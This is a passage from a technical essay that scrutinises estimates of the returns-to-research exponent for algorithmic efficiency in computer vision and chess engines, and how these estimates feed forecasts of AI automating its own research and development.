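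If the number of near-frontier experiments, K, stayed constant, then g_K is zero and the two-input formula reduces to g_A / g_L. For vision that is 1.45 again, whatever the value of ε. Past progress would have happened without growth in this input, so holding it fixed in future does not lower the exponent. If K had instead been falling, with g_K at −0.1 a year, the labour-only exponent would rise to 0.924 / (0.64 − 0.2) = 2.1 at an ε of two thirds.

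The threefold cut therefore relies on the assumptions that raw compute is the right measure of experiments and that its growth contributed to past progress in proportion to its share of the budget. If researchers used most of the new compute to run the same number of experiments on bigger networks, the cut is too large.

Josephson (2025), in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, identifies whether improvements transfer from small models to large ones as a crux. If small experiments are informative, a laboratory with fixed compute can run many useful ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence as mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

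Testing ideas at a thousandth of full size multiplies the number of useful experiments by a thousand in every year, which doesn't change that number's growth rate. The exponent is affected only if extrapolation from small experiments to full size improves over time.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Everything so far has used the Cobb–Douglas form, which builds in a particular answer to how well researchers can stand in for missing compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the condition for explosive growth in each case, with compute fixed and AI able to do all the work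 of human researchers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition | What λ/β must exceed if ε starts at two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 (substitutes) | λ > β | 1 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | (1 − ε)λ > β | 3 |
| σ below 1 (complements) | β < 0 | no positive value is enough |

If labour and compute are substitutes, abundant labour eventually makes up for fixed compute, and the threshold is 1 again. If they are complements, research input approaches a ceiling set by the fixed compute, and growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

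Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. They compared how far the companies shifted from people towards compute and got a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

Another version of the estimate replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Each experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs cannot replace each other at all.

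Whitfill and Wu report that this contrast holds across their robustness checks, but it holds in only most of them. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1 but within about one standard error of it. So even the version that favours substitutes does not do so reliably.

The near-frontier version has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the equation fits 98% of the variation.

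The one-third figure looks doubtful too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe how, before the final run begins, companies use compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Final runs made up an estimated 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An error in the level would not matter if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

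Strong complementarity would lower the exponent and also undermine its calculation. As the number of AI researchers grows and compute stays fixed, ε rises towards 1 and the labour-only exponent falls towards zero. Davidson cites an estimate of σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If ε starts at two thirds and σ is 0.7, a hundredfold increase in labour raises ε to about 0.93. With a λ/β of 1.45, the labour-only exponent is then only 0.1.

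Research would also have a maximum speed. Davidson calculates that unlimited labour could raise AI software progress to at most six times today's rate if σ is about 0.7, and 32 times if it is 0.83. He finds limits below ten implausible, given how much abundant labour could do to design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, and concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. But he assumes that compute and labour start with equal shares. With a compute share of two thirds, the limits fall to about 2.8 and 7.6, so by his own standard σ would have to be even closer to 1.

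Greenblatt's figures are evidence against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute. In them, compute rises by eight orders of magnitude and labour by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, most of the new compute should have been useless. The argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, whose number did not rise.

In the extreme case where those experiments alone limited progress and their number stayed constant, research input did not grow, so the growth-rate ratio would have a denominator of zero. Steady progress with constant input implies that β is zero. Efficiency would then keep improving at its old rate after automation, and the growth in vision authors would not help estimate the returns to research.

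## How far each choice moves the exponent

The returns exponent, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency grew 10% more slowly than Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, r is also 10% lower, or about 1.31 instead of 1.45. r is inversely proportional to the growth rate of research input, so if the number of authors grew 10% faster than measured, r is 1.45 divided by 1.1, or 1.32.

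The exponent is above 1 only if research input doubles more slowly than efficiency. Neither headline estimate is far from 1. The estimate of 1.45 falls to about 1 if the measured growth rate for efficiency is too high by a factor of 1.2 and the measured growth rate for the number of authors is too low by the same factor, because 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.44. The estimate of 0.82 rises to about 1 if both rates are wrong in the opposite directions by a factor of only about 1.1.

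The rule applies to growth rates, not to errors in the underlying counts. If the number of authors rose 300-fold between 2012 and 2022 instead of nearly 600-fold, it doubled 8.2 times instead of 9.2, and r rises from 1.45 to about 1.6. The same twofold error changes r much more when the input grows slowly. In Tamay Besiroglu's salary-weighted series, research input in vision grew only about fivefold from 2012 to 2020, or 2.3 doublings. With the sixteen-month doubling time for efficiency, this gives an r of 2.6, but one more doubling of input would lower it to 1.8 and one fewer would raise it to 4.6. High exponents come from slow-growing inputs, so they are the most sensitive to counting errors.

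### Exponents for a range of doubling times

The table gives r for four efficiency doubling times. The two headline figures are 9 and 16 months, and 4 and 25 months are the ends of the 95% interval around the 9-month figure.

| Input doubles every | Basis of the input figure | Efficiency: 4 months | 9 months | 16 months | 25 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | Inferred: papers on deep learning in vision | 2.8 | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
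| 13 months | Published: authors on deep learning in vision, 2012–2022 | 3.3 | 1.45 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 24 months | Illustrative | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 31 months | Published, but for all of AI: investment, 2012–2018 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 36 months | Illustrative | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 42 months | Published: salary-weighted vision authors, 2012–2020 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

If research input doubles every 13 months, as in the author series from Erdil and colleagues, r is above 1 when efficiency doubles every 9 months and below 1 when it doubles every 16. If input doubles every 24 months, both efficiency figures put r above 1, and only the slow end of the interval puts it slightly below. If input takes 31 months or more to double, no efficiency figure in the table puts r below 1.

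The row for papers is inferred from Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for vision, which is 1.26. If that estimate were a simple ratio based on the nine-month figure, the number of papers would double about every 11 months. The 11 months is approximate because their statistical method need not reproduce the simple ratio exactly.

The investment figures come from Hernandez and Brown, who cite the AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. Together they grew about fivefold in six years. US government contract spending on AI grew by almost as much, from about $150 million to $728 million. None of these figures is specific to vision, and much of the money went to things other than research.

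Nobody seems to have published a growth rate for all vision authors, including those who don't use deep learning. The illustrative rows show possible rates. If the number of vision authors doubled every 24 months, it would grow 32-fold over a decade. The number using deep learning grew nearly 600-fold, so their share of the field would have had to rise about 18-fold, for example from 5% to 90%. If the total doubled every 36 months, it would grow tenfold, and the share would have had to rise almost 60-fold, for example from 1% to 58%. *Attention is All They Need* (2022), a study of how vision papers changed over the decade, calls the field's recent growth unprecedented, which could fit either row.

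### Other definitions of efficiency

Even within Erdil and Besiroglu's model, r depends on how one summarises the result. With the 13-month author series, using the 8.1-month halving time implied by their central coefficients would raise r from 1.45 to 1.6. Harder accuracy targets raise r further, to 1.9 at 80% top-1 accuracy, 2.4 at 84%, and nearly 20 at 88%. The last value reflects the shape of the fitted curve near its ceiling much more than the productivity of vision researchers.

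Measuring efficiency in dollars would also give an extreme result. Hernandez and Brown describe DawnBench, a public contest to train networks cheaply, in which the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. That is a 184-fold reduction, or 7.5 doublings of efficiency. With the number of authors doubling every 13 months, r would be at least 8. But the saving came from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware, as well as better algorithms. It was also measured from the contest's own starting price, which nobody had yet tried hard to beat.

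### Matching the years

The sixteen-month figure covers 2012 to 2019, whereas the nine-month figure and the author counts cover 2012 to 2022. Dividing 13 by 16 therefore compares seven years of efficiency gains with the average growth in the number of authors over ten years. This mismatch doesn't matter if the number of authors grew at a constant rate, but the field was new in 2012 and its growth probably slowed.

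Erdil and colleagues report one ratio for the whole decade, without yearly author counts, so a matched calculation needs an assumption about timing. Efficiency rose 44-fold by 2019, which means that r was above 1 for those seven years only if the number of authors rose less than 44-fold. At a constant rate the number would have risen 86-fold, and r would be

ln 44 / ln 86 = 3.78 / 4.46 = 0.85

This value is slightly higher than 0.82 because a 44-fold gain in exactly seven years means doubling every 15.4 months, not every 16. If four fifths of the decade's logarithmic growth in authors had instead happened by 2019, the number of authors would have risen about 160-fold in the first seven years, and r would be 0.74.

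For r to reach 1, the number of authors would have to have risen 44-fold by 2019 and another 13-fold in the next three years, so its doubling time would have shortened from 15 months to less than 10. Growth usually slows in a field that starts from almost nothing, so matching the years is unlikely to produce an exponent above 1 for this pair of series.

The nine-month figure already matches the author series, but it is a single average, and Epoch AI notes that one cannot infer fluctuations within the period from such data. Using it throughout anyway, with the slowing author series above, would give an r of 1.27 up to 2019 and 2.2 afterwards, and the whole difference would come from the assumed slowdown in the number of authors.

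Two other series match more closely in time. Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold efficiency gain over the six years to 2018, while AI investment grew about fivefold. Since 25 is the square of 5, r is about 2. If input is instead measured by the number of authors, assuming it doubled every 13 months throughout, the same gain gives an r of 0.84. The two input measures therefore give different exponents even over the same years. Adjusting investment for rising salaries would raise its exponent above 2.

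The salary-weighted series ends in 2020, a year later than the data behind the sixteen-month figure. If all of its fivefold growth had come by 2019, r would be ln 44 / ln 5, or about 2.35. Unless input shrank in the final year, the remaining mismatch can lower the exponent from 2.6 by at most about 10%.

### Combining errors in both series

The corners of the table exaggerate the uncertainty, since both doubling times are unlikely to be at their extremes together. A better estimate combines the two errors in logarithms. Because ln r is the logarithm of the input doubling time minus the logarithm of the efficiency doubling time, independent errors combine as

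s_r² = s_A² + s_I²

where s_A, s_I and s_r are the standard deviations of the errors in the logarithms of the efficiency doubling time, the input doubling time and r.

For efficiency, assume that the logarithm of the doubling time follows a normal distribution centred on nine months. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the published interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months gives

s_A = ln(25.4 / 3.55) / 3.92 = 0.50

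Research input has no published interval, but one option is to treat the doubling times of 13 and 42 months as the ends of a 95% interval. The midpoint on a log scale is then about 23 months, close to the illustrative 24-month row, and the standard deviation s_I is 0.30. The combined standard deviation is √(0.50² + 0.30²) = 0.58. Under this assumption, r has a central value of 2.6 and a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8, with a probability of about 95% that it is above 1.

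Someone who is confident in the two-label author count might instead assume that the 13-month doubling time is right to within a factor of 1.5 either way, again with 95% confidence. Then s_I is 0.21, the central value of r is 1.45 with an interval from 0.5 to 4.2, and the probability that r is above 1 falls to about 75%.

The sixteen-month doubling time has no published interval either, but plausible changes to its dates and to AlexNet's training length give values between about 13 and 17 months. Treating that range as a 95% interval gives an s_A of only 0.07. With the author count as the input series, r is 0.82, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.25 and about a one in six chance of being above 1. With the wider range of input series and the same doubling time, the central r is 1.5 and the chance that r is above 1 is nearly 90%.

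Whether efficiency or input contributes more uncertainty depends on the efficiency study used. With the nine-month estimate, efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the variance in ln r, even when the input doubling time ranges from 13 to 42 months. With Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month estimate, input accounts for 90% or more. Their measurement therefore reduces the error in the numerator, but the choice of input series can still determine whether the exponent is above or below 1.

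These probabilities depend on the two errors being independent. They may be correlated, since an influx of newcomers could make the author count overstate effective research input in the same years that growing budgets inflated measured efficiency. If both growth rates are too high, the errors partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, the first interval narrows from 0.8–8 to 1.1–6. The calculation also assumes the law of motion is correct and leaves out experiment compute, so the probabilities reflect only measurement error.

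### Which pairings make sense

The nine-month figure fits best with the 13-month author series, because both cover 2012 to 2022 and concern published deep networks, including the large ones. This makes 1.45 the most coherent single estimate of how efficiency gains of every kind grew with the number of people working on them, though some of those gains may have depended on larger training budgets.

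Pairing the sixteen-month doubling time with the same author series is reasonable if the series is first adjusted to end in 2019, and probably gives an exponent between 0.7 and 0.85. This range assumes that research on efficient networks grew as fast as the field as a whole. That may not hold, because several later record holders, such as MobileNet, came from work on networks small enough for phones. If that work grew faster than the field, the right exponent is even lower.

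The sixteen-month figure also pairs fairly well with the salary-weighted series, which covers nearly the same dates. The resulting estimate of 2.35 to 2.6 is best treated as high, because the input series probably includes many people who switched to deep networks only after 2012.

The 4.6 in the table is harder to defend as a central estimate because it combines the efficiency figure more likely to include gains from growing budgets with the slowest-growing measure of input. Both choices push r upwards. The values based on AI-wide investment have a different weakness, since start-up funding could boom and then fall without much change in the number of people studying image recognition.

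The more defensible pairings give exponents from about 0.7 to 2.6. Assuming a compute share of two thirds would divide these by three, putting them all below 1.

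## When growth is not constant: the transient problem and the Bayesian estimate

Dividing one growth rate by another gives the right exponent only in a steady state, and the field may not have been in a steady state because it started almost from nothing in 2012. If efficiency grew quickly at first and more slowly later, its ten-year average mixes easy early gains with the returns to later effort. Solving the law of motion shows how large the resulting error can be.

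### Solving the law of motion

To solve the law, put everything that depends on efficiency on one side and everything that depends on research input on the other:

A^(β−1) dA = θ I^λ dt

Each side can then be integrated separately. Suppose that A starts at 1, that research input grows at a constant log rate g_I, and that efficiency initially grows at a rate a₀. The solution is

A(t)^β = 1 + (β a₀ / (λ g_I)) × (e^(λ g_I t) − 1)

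After enough time, the exponential term dominates. A^β then grows at the rate λ g_I, and A grows at the steady-state rate, (λ/β) g_I. In the early years, growth also depends on a₀, which need not equal the steady-state rate. Economists call this early phase a transient.

In vision, efficiency doubled every nine months on average for ten years, a rise of about 10,300-fold, while the number of authors grew by 0.637 a year, or 584-fold in total. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.4, so that the true r is 1. Over the decade A^0.4 rises from 1 to 40.3, and e^(λ g_I t) rises from 1 to 12.8. The solution then gives

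a₀ = 0.637 × 39.3 / 11.8 ≈ 2.13 a year

Efficiency therefore doubles every 3.9 months at the start. By the end, its growth rate has fallen to 0.67 a year, a doubling every 12.3 months. The average doubling time over the decade is still nine months and the simple ratio is still 1.45, although the true exponent is 1.

Other values of λ and β also give a true exponent of 1 and fit the same two averages:

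| λ and β | Doubling time at the start | Doubling time after ten years | Gain in the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 months | 10.2 months | 8-fold |
| 0.2 | 6.3 months | 11.2 months | 11-fold |
| 0.4 | 3.9 months | 12.3 months | 19-fold |
| 1 | 0.7 months | 13.0 months | 47-fold |

With λ and β at 1, efficiency would have to double in about three weeks at the start, which is hard to believe. With both at 0.1, a mild slowdown is enough, and it would be hard to detect in published results. Every row has the same average growth rates, as does a field with an r of 1.45 and no slowdown. We could distinguish these cases only by the path of progress between 2012 and 2022.

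### How large the error is

The size of the error follows from comparing the law at two dates. Erdil and colleagues divide one by the other, which removes θ and relates the change in the growth rate to the changes in efficiency and input. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

simple ratio = r × (1 + ln S / (λ ln G))

Here S is the factor by which the growth rate of efficiency fell between the two dates, and G is the factor by which research input rose. The formula holds whatever path the input took in between.

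For vision, ln G is 6.37. If the growth rate of efficiency halved over the decade, the simple ratio is too high by 11% when λ is 1, by 27% when λ is 0.4, and by more than 100% when λ is 0.1. Erdil and colleagues prove that if input rises steadily, the simple ratio approaches the true r as λ becomes large.

A plausible value of λ is therefore important. If λ is 0.6, the median Davidson and Houlden assume, the growth rate would have to fall 5.6-fold for a true exponent of 1 to produce a ratio of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis of research in general, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at any one time. This suggests that λ is below 1, where the simple ratio is less reliable.

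The ratio can also underestimate the true exponent, r. Matching the sixteen-month doubling time to seven years of author growth gives a ratio of about 0.85, but r is higher if the growth rate rose over those years. For r to be 1, the growth rate would have to rise 1.3-fold if λ is 0.4, or double if λ is 1.

How long a transient lasts depends on λ too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives an equation for how the growth rate itself changes. In the notation used here it is

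d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_I − β g_A

Growth slows when efficiency is growing faster than the steady-state rate, because the right-hand side is then negative, and speeds up when efficiency is growing more slowly. Close to the steady state, the gap between the actual and steady-state growth rates shrinks by about two thirds in 1/(λ g_I) years. For vision, this takes 1.6 years if λ is 1, nearly four years if λ is 0.4, and almost sixteen if λ is 0.1. A ten-year record is therefore long enough for most of the gap to close if λ is 1, but much too short if λ is 0.1.

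The paper uses the ratio anyway, on the grounds that algorithmic progress has historically been smooth and steady. According to the paper, the ratio will probably not hold if AI begins to accelerate its own development.

### Whether progress in vision slowed

The nine-month estimate cannot show a slowdown, because Erdil and Besiroglu's model assumes a constant rate. They considered estimating a separate level of efficiency for each year, but decided that the yearly estimates would be too noisy. Their finding that algorithms contributed a smaller share of progress in later years doesn't show a slowdown either, because in a model with a constant rate of algorithmic progress, that share can fall only if compute or data grew faster.

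The retraining experiments do give a path, with efficiency measured at three points. Relative to AlexNet, the starting point, Hernandez and Brown measured a 4.3-fold gain for GoogLeNet (September 2014) and a 44-fold gain for EfficientNet (May 2019). For any assumed λ, the closed-form solution then determines β. This method is a refinement of the simple ratio that Erdil and colleagues describe. The results below assume that the number of authors grew by 0.637 a year throughout.

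| Date used for AlexNet | Simple ratio | r if λ is 1 | r if λ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2012 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| End of 2012 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A later start date shortens the period, so the simple ratio rises. But it also makes the first gain look faster relative to later ones, so the fitted exponent falls. With λ at 0.4, the two methods give 0.93 and 0.56 for the same data.

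These fitted values are fragile, because progress at AlexNet's level came in jumps. None of the networks in the experiments beat GoogLeNet's record until 2017, when MobileNet and ShuffleNet raised the gain from 4.3-fold to 21-fold. If the middle point is early April 2017, just before MobileNet appeared, and AlexNet is dated to the start of 2012, the fitted r is about 3 when λ is 1. When λ is 0.4, no positive β fits, because progress seems to have sped up by more than the growth in the number of authors can explain.

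Three points are therefore too few to show whether progress in computer vision was slowing down. A better method has to allow for luck and sudden jumps, and it needs many more measurements of efficiency.

### The chess-engine test

Erdil and colleagues had such a record for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers have improved it continually since 2013. The developers measure each version's strength in Elo points, the standard chess rating scale. They have also measured how much strength extra computing time adds, which allows gains in strength to be converted to gains in efficiency. A gain of about 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling the computing time. For research input, the survey uses the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where the developers test proposed changes.

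Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the ratio of the two rates is 2.4. If these are yearly percentage increases rather than log growth rates, the ratio of log growth rates is 2.1.

The simple ratio is almost three times as high as the estimate from the full record. Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion to that record by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They let progress vary at random and occasionally jump, as it did in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate board positions. With 255 data points, they estimated λ at 0.392, β at 0.476 and r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

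They present the gap as an example of what happens when the conditions for the simple ratio fail, but they don't say how much each cause contributes. The fitted values suggest that a long transient could explain most of it. With λ at 0.392 and input growing by 0.23 a year, a departure from the steady state takes about eleven years, the length of the whole record, to shrink by two thirds. A 5.5-fold fall in the growth rate over ten years would be enough to produce a ratio of 2.4 from a true exponent of 0.825. The jump in 2020 may also have contributed, because it counts fully towards the average growth rate, while the fitted model can attribute part of it to chance.

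Erdil and colleagues also checked whether testing helped to predict progress. They fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one in which testing affected progress and one in which it did not. The first model gave the remaining 20% a probability about 16 times as high as the second did. This is only modest evidence that testing affects progress, and they chose the split so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. Otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on which model allowed for larger jumps.

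Dividing the vision ratio by three as well would be wrong. Input to vision research grew much more, so the same slowdown causes a smaller error. If the growth rate of vision efficiency had also fallen 5.5-fold, with the same λ, the ratio of 1.45 would correspond to a true exponent of about 0.86. If the growth rate had only halved, the true exponent would be about 1.13. The chess result shows that λ can be low enough in software research for a slowdown to matter, but it is not evidence that vision slowed down.

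The research input data also differ, since they count experiments for Stockfish and people for vision. Stockfish efficiency is based on the computation needed to run the program at a given strength, while vision efficiency is based on the computation needed for training. Even so, Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than vision in judging the returns to software research, because the Stockfish data are the best available. The Stockfish estimate of 0.825 is only a little more than one standard error below 1.

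### A Bayesian estimate from one observation

Maximum likelihood cannot work for vision, where the efficiency data consist of a single average growth rate. The law has three unknown constants, and each pair of efficiency measurements provides one equation, so estimating them would take four measurements even without random variation. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference. They started with a prior, a probability distribution over the constants, and updated it using the one observed growth rate.

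They first added random variation to the law of motion:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The first term is the ordinary law. In the second, dW is a small random shock and σ sets the size of the shocks. Expected progress is proportional to A^(−β) I^λ, but the spread around it is proportional to the square root of that quantity. The same happens when many independent attempts are added up, since a hundred times as many attempts bring a hundred times the expected progress but only ten times the spread. This version of the law has a known formula for the probability of reaching a given efficiency after any length of time, which is useful when the only observation spans ten years.

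The Bayesian estimate uses half-Cauchy priors for λ and β, which allow only positive values and give substantial probability to very large ones. Each has a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.078 to 12.7. Because r is the ratio of the two, its prior also has a median of 1, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. The prior therefore gives equal probability to values of r above and below 1.

The other two constants are harder, because their sizes depend on the units of measurement. Erdil and colleagues set efficiency and research input to 1 at the start, which only fixes the units. They also needed a typical time scale for early progress, and used 1/(r g_I). Early growth then has a typical rate of r g_I, which is the steady-state rate. They chose this time scale because input and efficiency have grown exponentially together in many fields.

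These are the results for vision and the three other kinds of software:

| Field | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.437 | 0.821 to 2.420 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.583 | 0.459 to 3.673 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.542 | 1.279 to 6.897 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.077 | 0.245 to 3.095 |

For vision, the upper end of the prior interval was about 1,400 times the lower end, and after the update it is about three times the lower end. The middle half of the posterior distribution runs from 1.243 to 1.597. Since 1 falls between the 5th and 25th percentiles, the probability that r is above 1 is roughly 85% to 90% under the model.

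Vision has the narrowest interval relative to its median, probably because its author count doubled about nine times. Author counts in the other fields doubled only two or three times, so a fast start or a run of luck could more easily explain their records. Linear programming has nearly the same simple ratio as vision, but its median is much lower and its interval is several times wider.

### What the interval leaves out

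The median of 1.437 is almost the same as the simple ratio, but this only weakly confirms the ratio because the prior favours initial growth rates near the steady state. In the earlier example with λ and β at 0.4, efficiency starts out growing 3.3 times as fast as the steady-state rate. Leaving aside an adjustment for random variation, the prior probability of a start at least that fast is about 19%. In the example with both at 1, efficiency starts out growing 17.7 times as fast as the steady-state rate, and the prior probability of a start at least that fast is about 4%.

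A researcher who expected a new field to begin with a burst of easy gains would choose a shorter time scale, and the observed average would then look slow by comparison. Erdil and colleagues found that in the update, such a shortfall tends to count partly as evidence of diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of r. They describe the choice of time scale as quite significant but publish results for only one.

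The model also assumes a form for the random variation. In one version, luck affects each unit of research independently. In another, it affects all research done at the same time in the same way, as might happen if one discovery suddenly made everyone's work easier. Erdil and colleagues say this choice generally affects the estimates of λ, β and r substantially. Vision provides only one observation, which Epoch AI points out is too few for any goodness-of-fit test, so we can't tell which version fits better.

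The interval also leaves out any error in the nine-month doubling time and the author series. Suppose these errors are independent of the model uncertainty, the nine-month figure has its published interval, and the doubling time for the number of authors is right to within a factor of 1.5. Combining all three sources of uncertainty on a log scale widens the 90% interval to about 0.5 to 4.1 and lowers the probability that r is above 1 to about 70%. With the sixteen-month figure instead of the nine-month one, the same method would probably centre the estimate below 1, because the prior pulls it towards the simple ratio.

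The Bayesian method is still preferable to the simple ratio, as Erdil and colleagues argue, because both rely on the law of motion but only the Bayesian method gives a range. However, the range from 0.821 to 2.420 is best understood as the uncertainty that remains if the two growth rates, the law of motion and the prior are all correct.

### Why λ and β cannot be separated

The estimates of λ and β for vision are much less certain than the estimate of r. The median is 1.410 for λ (90% interval 0.290 to 6.021) and 0.985 for β (90% interval 0.224 to 4.050). The upper end of each interval is about 20 times the lower end.

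This is because the single observation determines little except the ratio λ/β. Suppose we knew only that this ratio was exactly 1.45. The half-Cauchy priors would then give β a median of 0.83 and an interval of about 0.2 to 3.7, and λ a median of 1.20 and an interval of about 0.3 to 5.3. These are close to the published results, so the separate estimates of λ and β come mostly from the priors.

If efficiency and research input both grew exponentially, more data would not solve the problem, because their logarithms would have an exact linear relationship.

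Erdil and colleagues calculate that if the two logarithms have correlation ρ, the effective number of observations for estimating λ and β separately is the actual number times (1 − ρ²). Even at a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample is only 19% of the actual one.

For the US economy, for example, they estimated β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82). When they refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress. Those cases made the standard error of r enormous. When they excluded those cases, r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. In the Stockfish data, testing and efficiency were much less closely correlated, and the standard errors of λ and β were 0.079 and 0.066.

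Separating λ from β requires years in which research input departs from its trend, such as during a sudden hiring freeze. The more progress slows right after the freeze, the larger λ must be. A transient can also help, because how quickly growth approaches its steady-state rate depends on λ. Constant growth makes the simple ratio accurate, but it doesn't provide this variation, so λ and β can't be estimated separately.

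This matters to anyone who uses the separate values of λ and β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields and gets 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Halving both would leave their ratio unchanged but halve their difference, λ − β, which determines how quickly progress accelerates once AI does the research.

### When effort follows progress

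All of these methods assume that research input affects efficiency, but efficiency can also affect research input. AlexNet's success in 2012 led many people to take up neural networks, and later successes probably attracted more. The number of authors may therefore have grown partly because efficiency and accuracy were improving.

In the extreme case, researchers have no effect on progress. Suppose that efficiency doubles every nine months for unrelated reasons, and that each doubling attracts newcomers who raise the number of authors by 61%. The number of authors then doubles every 13 months and the simple ratio is 1.45, even though doubling the number of researchers would not affect efficiency. The Bayesian estimate cannot show this, because its prior allows only positive values of λ, which implies that researchers contribute.

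A milder form of feedback is less of a problem. If the law of motion is correct and θ is constant, steady growth still requires β g_A = λ g_I. The ratio is then correct even if every new author joined the field because of earlier progress.

The ratio goes wrong when something else raises efficiency and also attracts researchers. Faster chips or ideas from language processing could do both. In the law of motion, such influences appear as growth in θ, and the steady-state condition becomes

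β g_A = λ g_I + g_θ

If β is 1 and θ grows by 0.3 a year, the true exponent is (0.924 − 0.3) / 0.637, or about 0.98, instead of 1.45. With a smaller β, the same growth in θ would lower the exponent further.

In data with many observations, feedback can bias the estimate in either direction. If people join when progress looks easy, high input coincides with fast progress for reasons unrelated to the newcomers' work, and the estimate of their effect is too high. The estimate is too low if organisations add staff when progress stalls, because high input then coincides with slow progress. Erdil and colleagues warn that such feedback could overturn their finding that testing affects progress in Stockfish.

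The usual remedy in economics is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research input. For Stockfish, it might be an event that suddenly gave the project more donated computing time for reasons unrelated to chess. For vision, it might be a change in immigration rules that moved researchers into or out of the field. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish and found none that had enough data and was convincingly unrelated to progress. An instrument for vision would help little without a year-by-year record of efficiency, because a single average growth rate cannot show how progress responded when the number of researchers changed.

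## How the vision exponent enters forecasts of self-improving AI

Forecasts of self-improving AI need a value of r for a future in which AI systems do the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. In an August 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden start with a vision exponent of 1.4, the rounded median of the Bayesian estimate. They adjust it five times and arrive at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

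### The five adjustments

Their model uses a broader definition of efficiency than the vision data. "Software" doubles when an improvement is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the AI, so improvements that make each copy more capable also count.

| Adjustment | Factor | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient training also gives more capable AI | 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
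| Further gains after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 9/16 | 1.7 | The two vision doubling times |
| Software gets closer to its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 | A guess about how far away the limits are |

The first adjustment accounts for improvements in model quality. If training efficiency doubles, a company can train a model with twice the effective compute, which will be better at research. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest that this improvement is as useful as about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and settle on 2. With 1.7, their final estimate of r would be 1.02, and with 2.5 it would be 1.5.

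The second adjustment covers fine-tuning, better prompting and the software that lets a model use tools. Davidson and Houlden cite OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as an example of how much such methods can add, but concede that the returns may diminish steeply while the underlying model stays the same. They give no calculation for the factor of 1.45.

They also choose the compute factor by judgement. Elsewhere in the model they weight labour and experiment compute equally, and with those weights a factor of 0.75 is right if the number of useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. Using the threefold cut for a compute share of two thirds instead would lower the final estimate to 0.53.

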